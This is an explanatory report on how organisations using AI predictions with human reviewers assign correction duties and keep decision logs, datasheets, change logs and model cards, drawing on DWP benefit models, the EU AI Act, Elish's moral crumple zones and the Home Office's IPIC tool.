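# Accountability records for AI systems with human review: who corrects predictions and how model changes are documented

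## Human review of AI predictions and the records it needs

In human review of AI predictions, a person checks an AI system's predictions and corrects any errors. Benefits offices use human review for claims, hospitals for scans and employers for job applications. A *prediction* here is any output a model gives about a case, such as a flag, score, label or recommended action. The person assigned to check predictions is the *reviewer*. When a reviewer rejects or replaces a prediction in a single case, that is an *override*.

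Questions about a reviewed decision can come up long afterwards. For example, an applicant may ask why an office refused her claim a year earlier. By then the reviewer may have changed jobs and the supplier may have replaced the model, so the answer depends on what people wrote down at the time. The most important records are the decision log, the datasheet, the change log and the model card.

### From application to decision, and back to the model

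The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the risk of fraud when people request an advance on their first payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, the model calculates a probability of fraud from the claim data in real time. An employee reviews all the relevant information available for each high-risk request and approves or declines it. DWP trains the model on the outcomes of earlier requests and retrains it when performance drops significantly or a fairness check finds statistical disparities. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) showed a similar process as a six-step loop that starts with data from past claims and ends with the result of the review going back into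 the algorithm.

A reviewer's decision settles whether one person gets paid. It may also be used later to train the next version of the model, which could then learn any mistakes the reviewer made. This later use is easy to overlook.

DWP does not tell the employee reviewing a request whether the model referred it or what risk score it had, and it mixes a randomly chosen control group in with the high-risk requests. Both precautions make it harder to defer to the model. The control group also lets DWP compare the model with random selection, and in 2024/25 the model was around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk. However, both groups are judged by the human decision makers' conclusions, so an error they make equally often in both would not show up in that ratio.

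### An invented benefits office

DWP withholds most of the figures for this model, including how many requests it scores, so the example here uses an invented office. The office receives 10,000 applications a month, of which 800 have a real problem. A vendor supplies its model, version 1.0, which flags 1,000 applications, 600 correctly and 400 wrongly. The model misses the other 200 applications that have a problem. Staff review only the flagged applications.

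| Model 1.0, one month | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, goes to a reviewer | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged, no review | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Overall, 94 per cent of the predictions are right, only two percentage points more than for a model that never flagged anything. Two other figures are more informative: 60 per cent of the flags are right, and the model finds 75 per cent of the real problems. Of the 600 wrong predictions, reviewers see only the 400 wrongly flagged applications. Even a reviewer who corrected all 400 would leave the 200 missed problems in place.

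This blind spot comes more from the workflow than from the quality of the model. *Urgent Journal Messages*, a DWP record from October 2025, describes another of the department's tools, a model that flags messages from Universal Credit claimants when the wording may point to a risk of harm. The model processes around 2 million messages a month. In 2024 it caught 79.7 per cent of the urgent messages, but only 15.3 per cent of its flags were right, which DWP attributes to the rarity of urgent messages. Its flags are wrong far more often than those in the invented office. However, case managers also review the unflagged messages as part of their ordinary work, so they can add missing flags as well as remove wrong ones, whereas staff in the invented office see only the wrong flags and not the missed cases.

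### Approving each case or watching the system

The usual phrase for such arrangements, "human in the loop", is too broad. Dinstein and Kim, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, note that people use it both for supervising a model's training and for checking a system in live use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions: aviation, where the human must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses supply training data. A benefits reviewer may fill all three roles with a single click.

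Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop" by asking what happens if the human does nothing. The human is in the loop if no decision is then made, and on the loop if the decision goes ahead but the human could have stopped or changed it. An established scale of automation has neighbouring levels for a computer that acts once a person approves and one that acts unless a person vetoes in time. Baum and Laux think the scale obscures that the person's role differs in kind between these two levels.

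Whether a review happens before the prediction takes effect matters more than how long the review takes. If an office holds back a day's decisions until someone has gone through them, that person can still change each one. A manager who reads last week's log can only change how the system treats future cases, for instance by asking for retraining, because the logged decisions have already gone out. Baum and Laux also count setting limits in advance as a form of human control, provided that people can revisit the limits once they see how the system behaves.

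One system can combine these roles. In the hypothetical office, a reviewer must act on each of the 1,000 flagged applications before a decision takes effect, and staff can log each of these reviews. The other 9,000 go through without individual review, and nobody is in a position to intervene unless someone checks samples or monthly figures. If staff log only interventions, a missing entry could mean that someone checked and found no problem, or that nobody checked. Staff therefore need to log checks even when they don't intervene.

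### Three acts that go by the name of correction

"Correction" is another word that needs splitting up, since people use it for three different acts:

- Fixing the case. The reviewer removes a wrong flag and the application goes ahead.
- Fixing the training label, which is the answer attached to an example from which a model learns. The application enters the dataset as "no problem".
- Changing the model, by retraining it or by moving the score at which it raises a flag, so that it treats similar applications differently.

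Correcting a prediction, correcting a label and changing the model are separate steps, and doing one does not accomplish the others. Reviewers can clear 400 wrong flags in March and see 400 similar ones in April because nobody has corrected the labels or changed the model.

In DWP's message tool, case managers can add or remove the flag on a message, and agents can also attach a flag for use in retraining. Trained data scientists and developers maintain the model and can add new weights and search terms when they retrain it. According to the same record, the original labels came from an earlier manual process in which specialist agents flagged only messages containing particular key words, so some urgent messages without those words may be labelled non-urgent in the dataset. Case managers cannot correct this labelling fault by handling messages well.

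*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example with a similar division of powers. A radiologist who finds an error in an AI-generated report corrects it. A governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. None of these steps alters the model, which is why telling the vendor about the fault matters.

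Some faults also become visible only when many cases are compared. DWP's fairness assessment of July 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the advances model referred requests from different groups with how often human decision makers then refused them. The model referred requests from some age groups more often than requests from people aged 35 to 44, but its referrals for those groups were less likely to be correct. An employee deciding one request at a time could not have seen this. DWP judged it reasonable to keep using the model and decided to retrain it.

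### Provider and deployer

The people who can fix a case and those who can fix the model often work for different organisations. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its own work. In the invented case, the vendor is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. One organisation can be both. DWP, for example, lists no third party involved in its advances model.

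The two terms come from the European Union's AI Act, which attaches different powers and duties to each. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. If the system breaks the rules, the provider must make it comply, disable it, withdraw it or recall it. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The office's staff could therefore overturn a flag on their own authority, but the office would take on those duties if it substantially modified the model.

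These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including judging eligibility for essential public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys. The previous date for the sensitive uses was 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Systems already in service by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, a date also given in the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

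### Accountability

Holding someone to account for an error requires more than knowing who could have corrected it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge the explanation, and the actor may face consequences.

A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. It need not be able to punish anyone itself. Many ombudsmen cannot, and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He also rejects transparency as a synonym for accountability, because open files may be very useful to a forum, but publishing them does not oblige any particular forum to examine them.

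The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of EU and EEA EFTA citizens, acted as an accountability forum for the advances model when it discussed the details of the fairness assessment with DWP. It also drew on assurances from other bodies (IMA, 2026). The public transparency record offers much less to a claimant acting alone. DWP cites freedom of information law for leaving out the model's name, version, architecture and training data, so a claimant could not learn from the record which version had scored her request.

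The invented office is part of two such relations. When an applicant appeals, the office has to justify its decision to a tribunal or an ombudsman. It cannot explain why model 1.0 flagged the application unless the vendor first explains that to the office. So the office also has to act as a forum, with a contract that lets it question the vendor and attach consequences to the answers.

### The four records

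A forum's questions range from a single application to the whole history of a model, and they call for different documents.

| Record | Question it serves to answer |
|---|---|
| Decision log | What did the model predict in this case, who reviewed it, and what did they decide? |
| Datasheet | What data did the model learn from, where did they come from, and who labelled them? |
| Change log | What did someone change in the model or system, when, why, and with what effect? |
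| Model card | What is this version of the model for, how did it perform in tests, and what are its limits? |

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset should have a datasheet, like the sheet of operating characteristics and test results that comes with every electronic component. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) added the model card, a companion document of one or two pages for the trained model. The AI Act requires much of the same material. Technical documentation for high-risk systems must cover the version, the training data and relevant changes over the system's life, and the systems must be able to log events automatically.

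Datasheets, model cards, decision logs and change logs cannot replace one another. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets for tracking versions, although they wanted an updated datasheet with every updated dataset. A model card has a field for the version and how it differs from earlier ones, but its test results cover many cases at once, so they don't show whether a reviewer opened a particular application. The decision log should record that, but it is little help in explaining a flag unless each entry names the model version that raised it. With the version number, an investigator can go from the entry to the matching model card and line of the change log, and from there to the datasheet for the data behind that version.

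## Assigning responsibility for correcting predictions

A decision log can show that a reviewer opened an application and left a wrong flag in place, but it shows much less about whether the reviewer had the authority, time and information to act differently. An office that uses a model therefore has to decide in advance who may override a prediction, who resolves disagreements, who watches for patterns across cases, who may suspend the model and who can change it.

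### From the single case to the model

How much power a reviewer needs depends on the system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, compare a factory robot, which might need a stop button, with an AI tool that assesses university applications, where it might be enough that a person can disregard a recommendation and forward possible problems to the provider. A benefits flag is more like the admissions tool, because the office can hold back a decision while someone reads the file. In either case, the reviewer must be able to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no difference "pseudo-options", and give a broken stop button as an example. A reviewer also has a pseudo-option if clearing a flag requires a manager's signature that the manager never gives.

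Two reviewers may disagree with each other, the office and the vendor may disagree over whether a run of wrong flags amounts to a fault in the model, and staff may disagree about whose job something is. A disputed application waits unless there is a procedure for escalating the dispute. The checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes an escalation procedure for unclear or disputed assignments.

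Someone who sees aggregate results should watch for patterns, because faults like the age-group differences in DWP's advances model do not show up in single cases.

Suspending the model has much larger consequences than overriding one flag. The invented office would have to check all 10,000 applications by hand, check a random selection or pay without checking. Whoever may suspend the model therefore needs authority over staff and payments, so it should probably be a manager. Where seconds count, front-line staff may also need this power. In an air traffic control example from Gaube and colleagues, front-line controllers and their supervisors can both disable a malfunctioning system.

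In the invented case, the office can report a fault, ask for a change or stop using the model, but only the vendor can retrain it.

### Who is suited to what

Front-line staff are well placed to override single predictions because they have the file open, can phone the applicant and can act before a decision takes effect. But they see only their own cases, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can undermine oversight by rewarding staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

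A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes if they examine the file independently instead of reading the first reviewer's conclusion and agreeing with it. Reviewing every flag twice would turn 1,000 checks a month into 2,000, and each reviewer might be less careful because the other is there. Double review makes more sense for the decisions that would hurt an applicant most, such as refusals.

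Domain experts bring knowledge that front-line staff may lack, but they are scarce and tend to redo the system's work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. All four groups later judged this inefficient and thought it more sensible to concentrate on a subset, such as unusual answers and tests with no points or full points. Participants in three of the groups also wanted a clearer account of their responsibilities, and one group designed an interface that separated finding errors from fixing them. A workshop with 12 people is weak evidence, but the result fits the common practice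 of sending difficult cases to experts and leaving routine ones to others.

The vendor knows how it built the model and can change it, but it does not know the applicant, has no authority to decide a claim and may have a commercial interest in playing faults down. If it built its system on another company's general-purpose model, it might also be unable to explain a fault that the office reports. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment systems built this way. It concludes that gaps in what the model's supplier discloses can make it harder for the system's provider to show that it complies with the law, and for the deployer to oversee the system.

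Applicants know their own circumstances and have the strongest motive to point out an error. Punzi and colleagues note that the AI Act gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to a meaningful explanation from the deployer, which would help them appeal. But appeals take effort and come after the harm. In the invented office, the 200 people whose problem the model missed also have little reason to complain. Appeals are valuable as a remedy and for finding wrong flags, but an office that relied on them for corrections would learn almost nothing about missed cases.

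### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Gaube and colleagues propose a framework that organises these roles, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, which means that an organisation has to choose people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure. They call these people overseers, a group that includes reviewers as well as people who never look at individual cases.

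The framework has two main parts. The *task layer* covers the job itself, the AI system, the people who do the job with it and the organisation around them. The *oversight layer* covers the task of overseeing that work, together with its own personnel, organisation and, where useful, technology such as warning systems. Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three:

- Real-time oversight deals with single predictions. The overseer can halt, modify or override one before it does harm.
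- Systemic oversight deals with many cases together. The overseer can recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, or change the way people work with it.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A hospital's compliance officer might, for example, use patient reports to order retraining.

Overseers in all three layers go through the same loop of *monitor*, *assess risk*, *decide* and *intervene*, though they can also decide to do nothing. A benefits reviewer might notice that a flag rests on an out-of-date address, judge that the applicant could wrongly lose a payment, decide to reject the flag, and clear it. An analyst in the systemic layer might notice that reviewers now reject twice as many flags for one group of applicants, judge that the model treats this group unfairly, decide that the model needs attention, and report the problem to the vendor. The intervention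 changes the situation that overseers monitor, and the loop starts again.

Overseers can pass risks they cannot deal with to another layer. The layers consist of roles, so one person may belong to several. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides its errors and reports a recurring fault is both a user and an overseer.

Gaube and colleagues also set out the conditions for the loop to work. To monitor, people need relevant information and must be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation, and coordination with other overseers. The intervention must also be feasible, since even a person with full authority might not use a measure that takes too long or costs too much.

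Their template turns all this into a form. Its first part describes the task layer, including the system's level of autonomy and its known failure modes. The next part has entries for each relevant oversight layer:

- the purpose, goals and risks of the oversight task
- the technology that supports it, and how that technology can fail
- the overseers' competencies, authority, responsibilities and intentions, including the thresholds at which they act and the escalation procedures
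- the organisation, including reporting channels, coordination with other teams and limits on resources.

The last part records the steps of the loop: which signals overseers monitor and how often, how they assess risk, what rules or judgement they use to decide, how they document their reasons, and which interventions they can make and when. Users can leave out entries that do not apply to them.

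Members of the group tried the template on four uses of AI, including hiring. In the hiring example, applicants record video interviews, software transcribes their answers, and an evaluation module trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates each person's suitability from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound or non-native English can cause transcription errors that lower an applicant's rating.

| Layer | Overseer | What the overseer monitors | Possible interventions |
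|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Transcription errors, sound quality and accents for each applicant | Ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Performance over time, such as shifts in ratings between groups | Warn the other layers; stop the module |
| Compliance | Compliance officers | Whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the other layers; stop the module; suggest solutions |

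When they documented the roles and decision thresholds, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that responsibility would be diffused across two formally designated overseers. They concluded that the process needed clearer role definitions and accountability mechanisms. They do not identify the two overseers, but the completed form suggests how responsibility could become diffused. The technician and the compliance officers can all stop the module and all act at their own discretion, so each side could wait for the other. The form also has no entry for the overseers' authority, although the template provides a place for one and the air traffic control form includes it.

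The exercise shows that filling in a form can expose a gap before anyone gets hurt. However, the people who filled it in had helped to design it, and they did not test whether organisations that use the template correct more errors.

### What the AI Act requires

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act divide the work of human oversight between provider and deployer. These are among the high-risk duties that start to apply in December 2027. Under Article 14, in the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

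- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay. A provider that becomes aware of such a risk must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it. The law therefore covers how deployers refer problems to providers,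 at least for serious faults.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act places the duty to suspend use of a system on the deployer as an organisation. It does not specify who within the organisation makes that decision, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Providers have less latitude, because their quality management system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff.

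Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14 does not require two reviewers for benefits decisions, so the office may use one.

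Having a reviewer does not release the office from any of these duties. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission has confirmed that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. In its non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission also announced further guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers.

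### The moral crumple zone

A person assigned to oversee an automated system can be blamed for failures over which they had limited control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology.

Elish's main examples are accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full during the accident.

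In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, the plane stalled and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning had stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. It then came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, even though lowering the nose was the correct response. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

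In the third accident, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off in self-driving mode. The safety driver, who had been looking down, was the person facing possible criminal charges when Elish wrote.

Elish argues that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the people who designed the controls, postponed the maintenance or switched off the brakes. She does not claim that these operators made no mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient should not take. In its example, the nurse who serves as the human in the loop takes the blame for failing to catch the error.

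A benefits reviewer could end up in the same position. If a wrong flag leads to a wrong refusal, the reviewer's name is on the decision, but the file doesn't list the people who chose the model, set the workload or wrote the screen text.

Elish acknowledges a limit to the argument. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents became widely known only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already established the fault. This suggests that evidence showing what a reviewer could see and do could help protect the reviewer, if investigators can reconstruct the events from it quickly.

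### Can an office assign the means along with the duty?

The main reply to Elish is that an employer can give overseers what the operators in her examples lacked. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs four things:

- causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation
- self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive
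- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

In their view, the first three conditions together are sufficient for moral responsibility. On this account, holding a reviewer responsible for an error is fair only if the office has met them.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that real choice matters. In a simulation, 274 people monitored a delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen showed six possible actions each time, and an AI system left six, four, two or only one of them available. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but they did not hold the developer any more responsible. Those with two, four or six available actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

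The experiment measured what online volunteers felt in a simulation. Elish is concerned with how other people assign blame, and their judgments may not match those feelings. A reviewer whose only practical option is to approve may feel little responsibility for an error and still get all the blame for it.

The reply is convincing for the 400 wrong flags in the invented office. The office can let reviewers clear flags without a manager's approval, show them the reasons for each flag, tell them that 40 per cent of flags are wrong, and give them enough time to check. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 flags a month takes 250 hours. An office that pays for only 100 hours allows six minutes per flag, so it should not blame a reviewer for missing something that takes 15 minutes to find.

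The reply is less convincing about attention and skill. Elish thinks the Air France pilots had enough information to react, but that the system had left them poorly prepared to do so. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated planes and so had little practice flying by hand. An office can give reviewers authority through a job description, but they need training and practice to keep up their skills. The office would then have to measure whether they catch errors.

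The applications with the 200 missed problems never reach a reviewer, so giving reviewers more authority, time or information about flagged cases does not help. The office cannot fairly hold reviewers responsible for these problems and has to assign them to someone else.

### A responsibility table for the benefits office

Managers often record such assignments in a RACI matrix, which shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) explains that several people can share responsibility for the work, but only one is accountable and has "yes or no authority" over it. In the invented office's table, the "final say" column likewise names one role for every task except the last.

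| Task | Who does the work | Who has the final say | Hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or uphold a flag | Reviewer | Reviewer | Sends disputed cases to the benefits specialist |
| Settle disputed cases | Benefits specialist | Benefits specialist | Returns the decision and reasons to the reviewer |
| Watch for patterns in overrides | Analyst | Service manager | Alerts the service manager to unusual changes |
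| Suspend the model | Service manager | Service manager | Tells reviewers and the vendor |
| Report a fault to the vendor | Analyst | Service manager | Sends examples and the version number to the vendor's support lead |
| Investigate and change the model | Vendor's developers | Vendor's product manager | Tells the service manager the cause and the planned change |
| Decide appeals | Appeals officer | Appeals officer | Tells the analyst when a flag was wrong |
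| Look for problems that the model missed | Nobody | Nobody | None |

The hand-over to the vendor needs a named person on each side. The vendor's developers can do little with a complaint that the model "flags too many people", but a list of 30 wrongly flagged applications with dates and a version number might let them find the cause. Until they do, the service manager decides whether the office keeps using the model.

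The gap is in the last row. The office may assume that the vendor looks for missed problems because they affect the model's accuracy, while the vendor may assume that the office does because only the office has the case files. The analyst's reports come from overrides and appeals, so the vendor hears almost exclusively about wrong flags. It could respond by making the model flag fewer applications. Wrong flags and overrides would then fall, and everyone would see an improvement, even if the model now missed 300 problems a month instead of 200.

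To close the gap, the office could make the analyst responsible for arranging checks on a random sample of unflagged applications. About one in 45 of these has a problem the model missed, so reviewers would have to check 450 to find ten on average, which would add 45 per cent to their workload. The service manager may decide that a smaller sample is enough, but the table would at least show who made that choice.

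Someone also needs to be responsible for the table. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* has a "no gaps" item in its checklist, which calls for organisations to maintain responsibility assignments across system updates, handovers and reorganisations. If the analyst leaves and nobody takes over the role, reviewers can go on clearing the same wrong flags every month without anyone reporting them to the vendor.

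## Recording each correction

The analyst in the benefits office can send the vendor 30 wrongly flagged applications only if reviewers have left a usable entry for each one. An entry such as "Flag rejected, 12 March" has too little detail for a developer to reproduce the error or for an appeals officer to judge the reviewer's work. A decision log needs at least eleven fields. Software can fill in most of them when the reviewer opens and closes a case, so the reviewer enters only the decision and the reason.

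| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Case | Nobody can match the entry to an application |
| Time | Nobody can tell whether the review came before the decision took effect |
| Model snapshot | The vendor may test a different version and fail to reproduce the error |
| Input version | An investigator sees today's file instead of the data that the model scored |
| Prediction and score | A borderline flag looks the same as a confident one |
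| What the reviewer saw | The office may blame a reviewer for missing a document that was not on the screen |
| Reviewer's role | Nobody can check whether the person had the authority and training to decide |
| Decision | Nobody knows whether the flag stood |
| Reason | The analyst can count overrides but cannot look for their causes |
| Time spent | A ten-second click looks the same as a 15-minute check |
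| Later outcome | The office knows that the reviewer disagreed with the model, but not who was right |

A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that never refers to any other version. A label such as "current model" doesn't identify a snapshot, because the vendor can change which version it refers to.

Input data change too. Applicants move house, employers correct payslips, and a case file usually shows only the latest details. If the model flagged an application because of an old address and staff updated the address a week later, an investigator who then opened the file would find nothing to explain the flag. The log therefore needs a copy of the input the model used, or a pointer to a stored version of it.

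The record should list both what the reviewer saw and what the office deliberately withheld from them. DWP, for instance, does not show its employees the risk score. If the log does not note this, a later reader might assume that a high score swayed the decision.

A very short review time can show that the reviewer didn't read the whole file, since nobody can read 20 pages in ten seconds. A long review time is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have left the case open during a phone call or lunch.

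The field for the later outcome starts empty, and someone has to fill it in after an appeal or when new evidence arrives. For many upheld flags, that never happens. The field should then read "not known", because an applicant who did not appeal may still have been right.

### One wrongly flagged application

Suppose the model flags an application because the applicant's address differs from the one in the housing register. The register is out of date because she moved in January, as the tenancy agreement in her file shows. The table compares the entry a reviewer might leave after finding the agreement and clearing the flag with the entry that would exist if the reviewer had simply clicked "accept".

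| Field | Complete entry | Bare click |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 2026-03-0417 | Application 2026-03-0417 |
| Time | 12 March 2026, 10:42, before the payment decision | 12 March 2026 |
| Model snapshot | Version 1.0, with the vendor's snapshot identifier | Blank |
| Input version | Application form of 10 March; housing register extract of 1 March | Blank |
| Prediction and score | Flag for an address mismatch; score 0.71, with flags raised from 0.60 | Blank |
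| What the reviewer saw | Flag, score and stated cause; opened the form and the tenancy agreement | Blank |
| Reviewer's role | Front-line reviewer, ID R07 | Blank |
| Decision | Flag rejected; application goes ahead | Accepted |
| Reason | Input out of date. "Tenancy agreement of 9 January confirms new address. Register still has the old one." | Blank |
| Time spent | 14 minutes | Blank |
| Later outcome | Housing register confirmed the new address on 20 March | Blank |

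The word "accepted" is ambiguous, since a newcomer to the office could think the reviewer accepted the application. If the office refuses the claim and the applicant appeals, the appeals officer will want to know why the reviewer did not act on the tenancy agreement. The bare entry would be the same whether the reviewer never looked, the screen did not display the document, or the document arrived that afternoon.

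### Why acceptances need reasons

Recording details only for overrides, the cases in which something was visibly wrong, would save effort but make the log almost useless to the appeals officer. Appeals come from applicants whose flags a reviewer upheld, because applicants whose flags were cleared have nothing to appeal. The log would also lack the denominator for any rate the office might want to compute.

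Asking for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the model also makes disagreeing take longer than agreeing. If an explanation takes two minutes to write and the office allows six minutes per flag, a reviewer who disagrees would spend a third of that time writing. Requiring an explanation in all 1,000 cases would remove this difference but take about 33 hours a month.

Compulsory explanations can turn into boilerplate, though. A reviewer who types "checked, agree" in 600 cases records little more than a click would. Asking reviewers to name the document that supports the flag may work better. This takes seconds, and a reviewer who cannot find such a document probably should not uphold the flag. The office could then ask for a full explanation in a random sample of cases, with acceptances and overrides equally likely to be selected.

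### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action a caseworker should consider next. The requirements for accepting a recommendation differ from those for rejecting one. *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom of information ruling by the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out the Home Office's account of how IPIC works. "Business rules" include or exclude records that meet certain conditions. The results appear in order of priority, and managers can narrow them. A member of staff then accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and otherwise rejects it. Although the Home Office says that IPIC "is not trained", which makes it a set of written rules rather than a model that learned from past cases, its caseworkers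 are in much the same position as the benefits reviewers.

The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents, including training materials, after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the ICO. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse. The group argues that officials facing demanding targets and backlogs may rubber-stamp recommendations because accepting is less work.

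The explanation is also missing where the affected person would most need it. The recommendations inform decisions such as detention, removal and the denial of services, according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*.

The Home Office says that staff make the decisions. It told the ICO that it encourages them to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in the main casework systems to carry it out. The Home Office also checks its data and business rules every year on a random sample.

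The separate entry in the casework system is a safeguard because it gives staff another chance to stop, although the same person might make it moments after clicking "accept". The lack of acceptance targets only partly answers Privacy International's concern about pressure to get through cases. An official with a backlog to clear can have a reason to prefer the quicker click even if nobody counts acceptances. The Home Office says the yearly checks cover data and rules, but it does not mention checking whether caseworkers had good grounds for accepting.

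None of this proves that caseworkers rubber-stamp recommendations, because the training materials are evidence of how the Home Office designed the tool rather than how people use it. To find out, an auditor would have to compare a sample of accepted recommendations with the underlying files. Log entries that contain no reasons would be of little help.

The Home Office says that it does not use IPIC for decisions on entry applications, removal directions or immigration bail, but Privacy International points to training materials that mention bail conditions and deportations. In its 2024 ruling, the ICO accepted the Home Office's account and allowed it to keep the remaining passages secret, on the grounds that people could use them to evade immigration controls.

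### The complaint about IPIC

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which helps staff decide whether people on immigration bail must keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Staff can only accept or reject the second tool's recommendation. They used it for more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days in 2023, according to Home Office figures in Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

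Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* makes the legal claim that human review is so weak that some decisions may in effect be fully automated. Its other claims concern the lack of information for migrants, how long the Home Office keeps data, and the absence of a proper assessment of the privacy risks. Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make the processing lawful.

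Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. The ICO does not appear to have announced a decision as of early December 2026, so the claims remain allegations. IPIC still seems to be in use, since *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, lists it among the AI tools that the immigration system is trialling or using. The delay may have little to do with the merits of the complaint. *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (Computer Weekly, 2026) describes a wider dispute in which critics accuse the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints.

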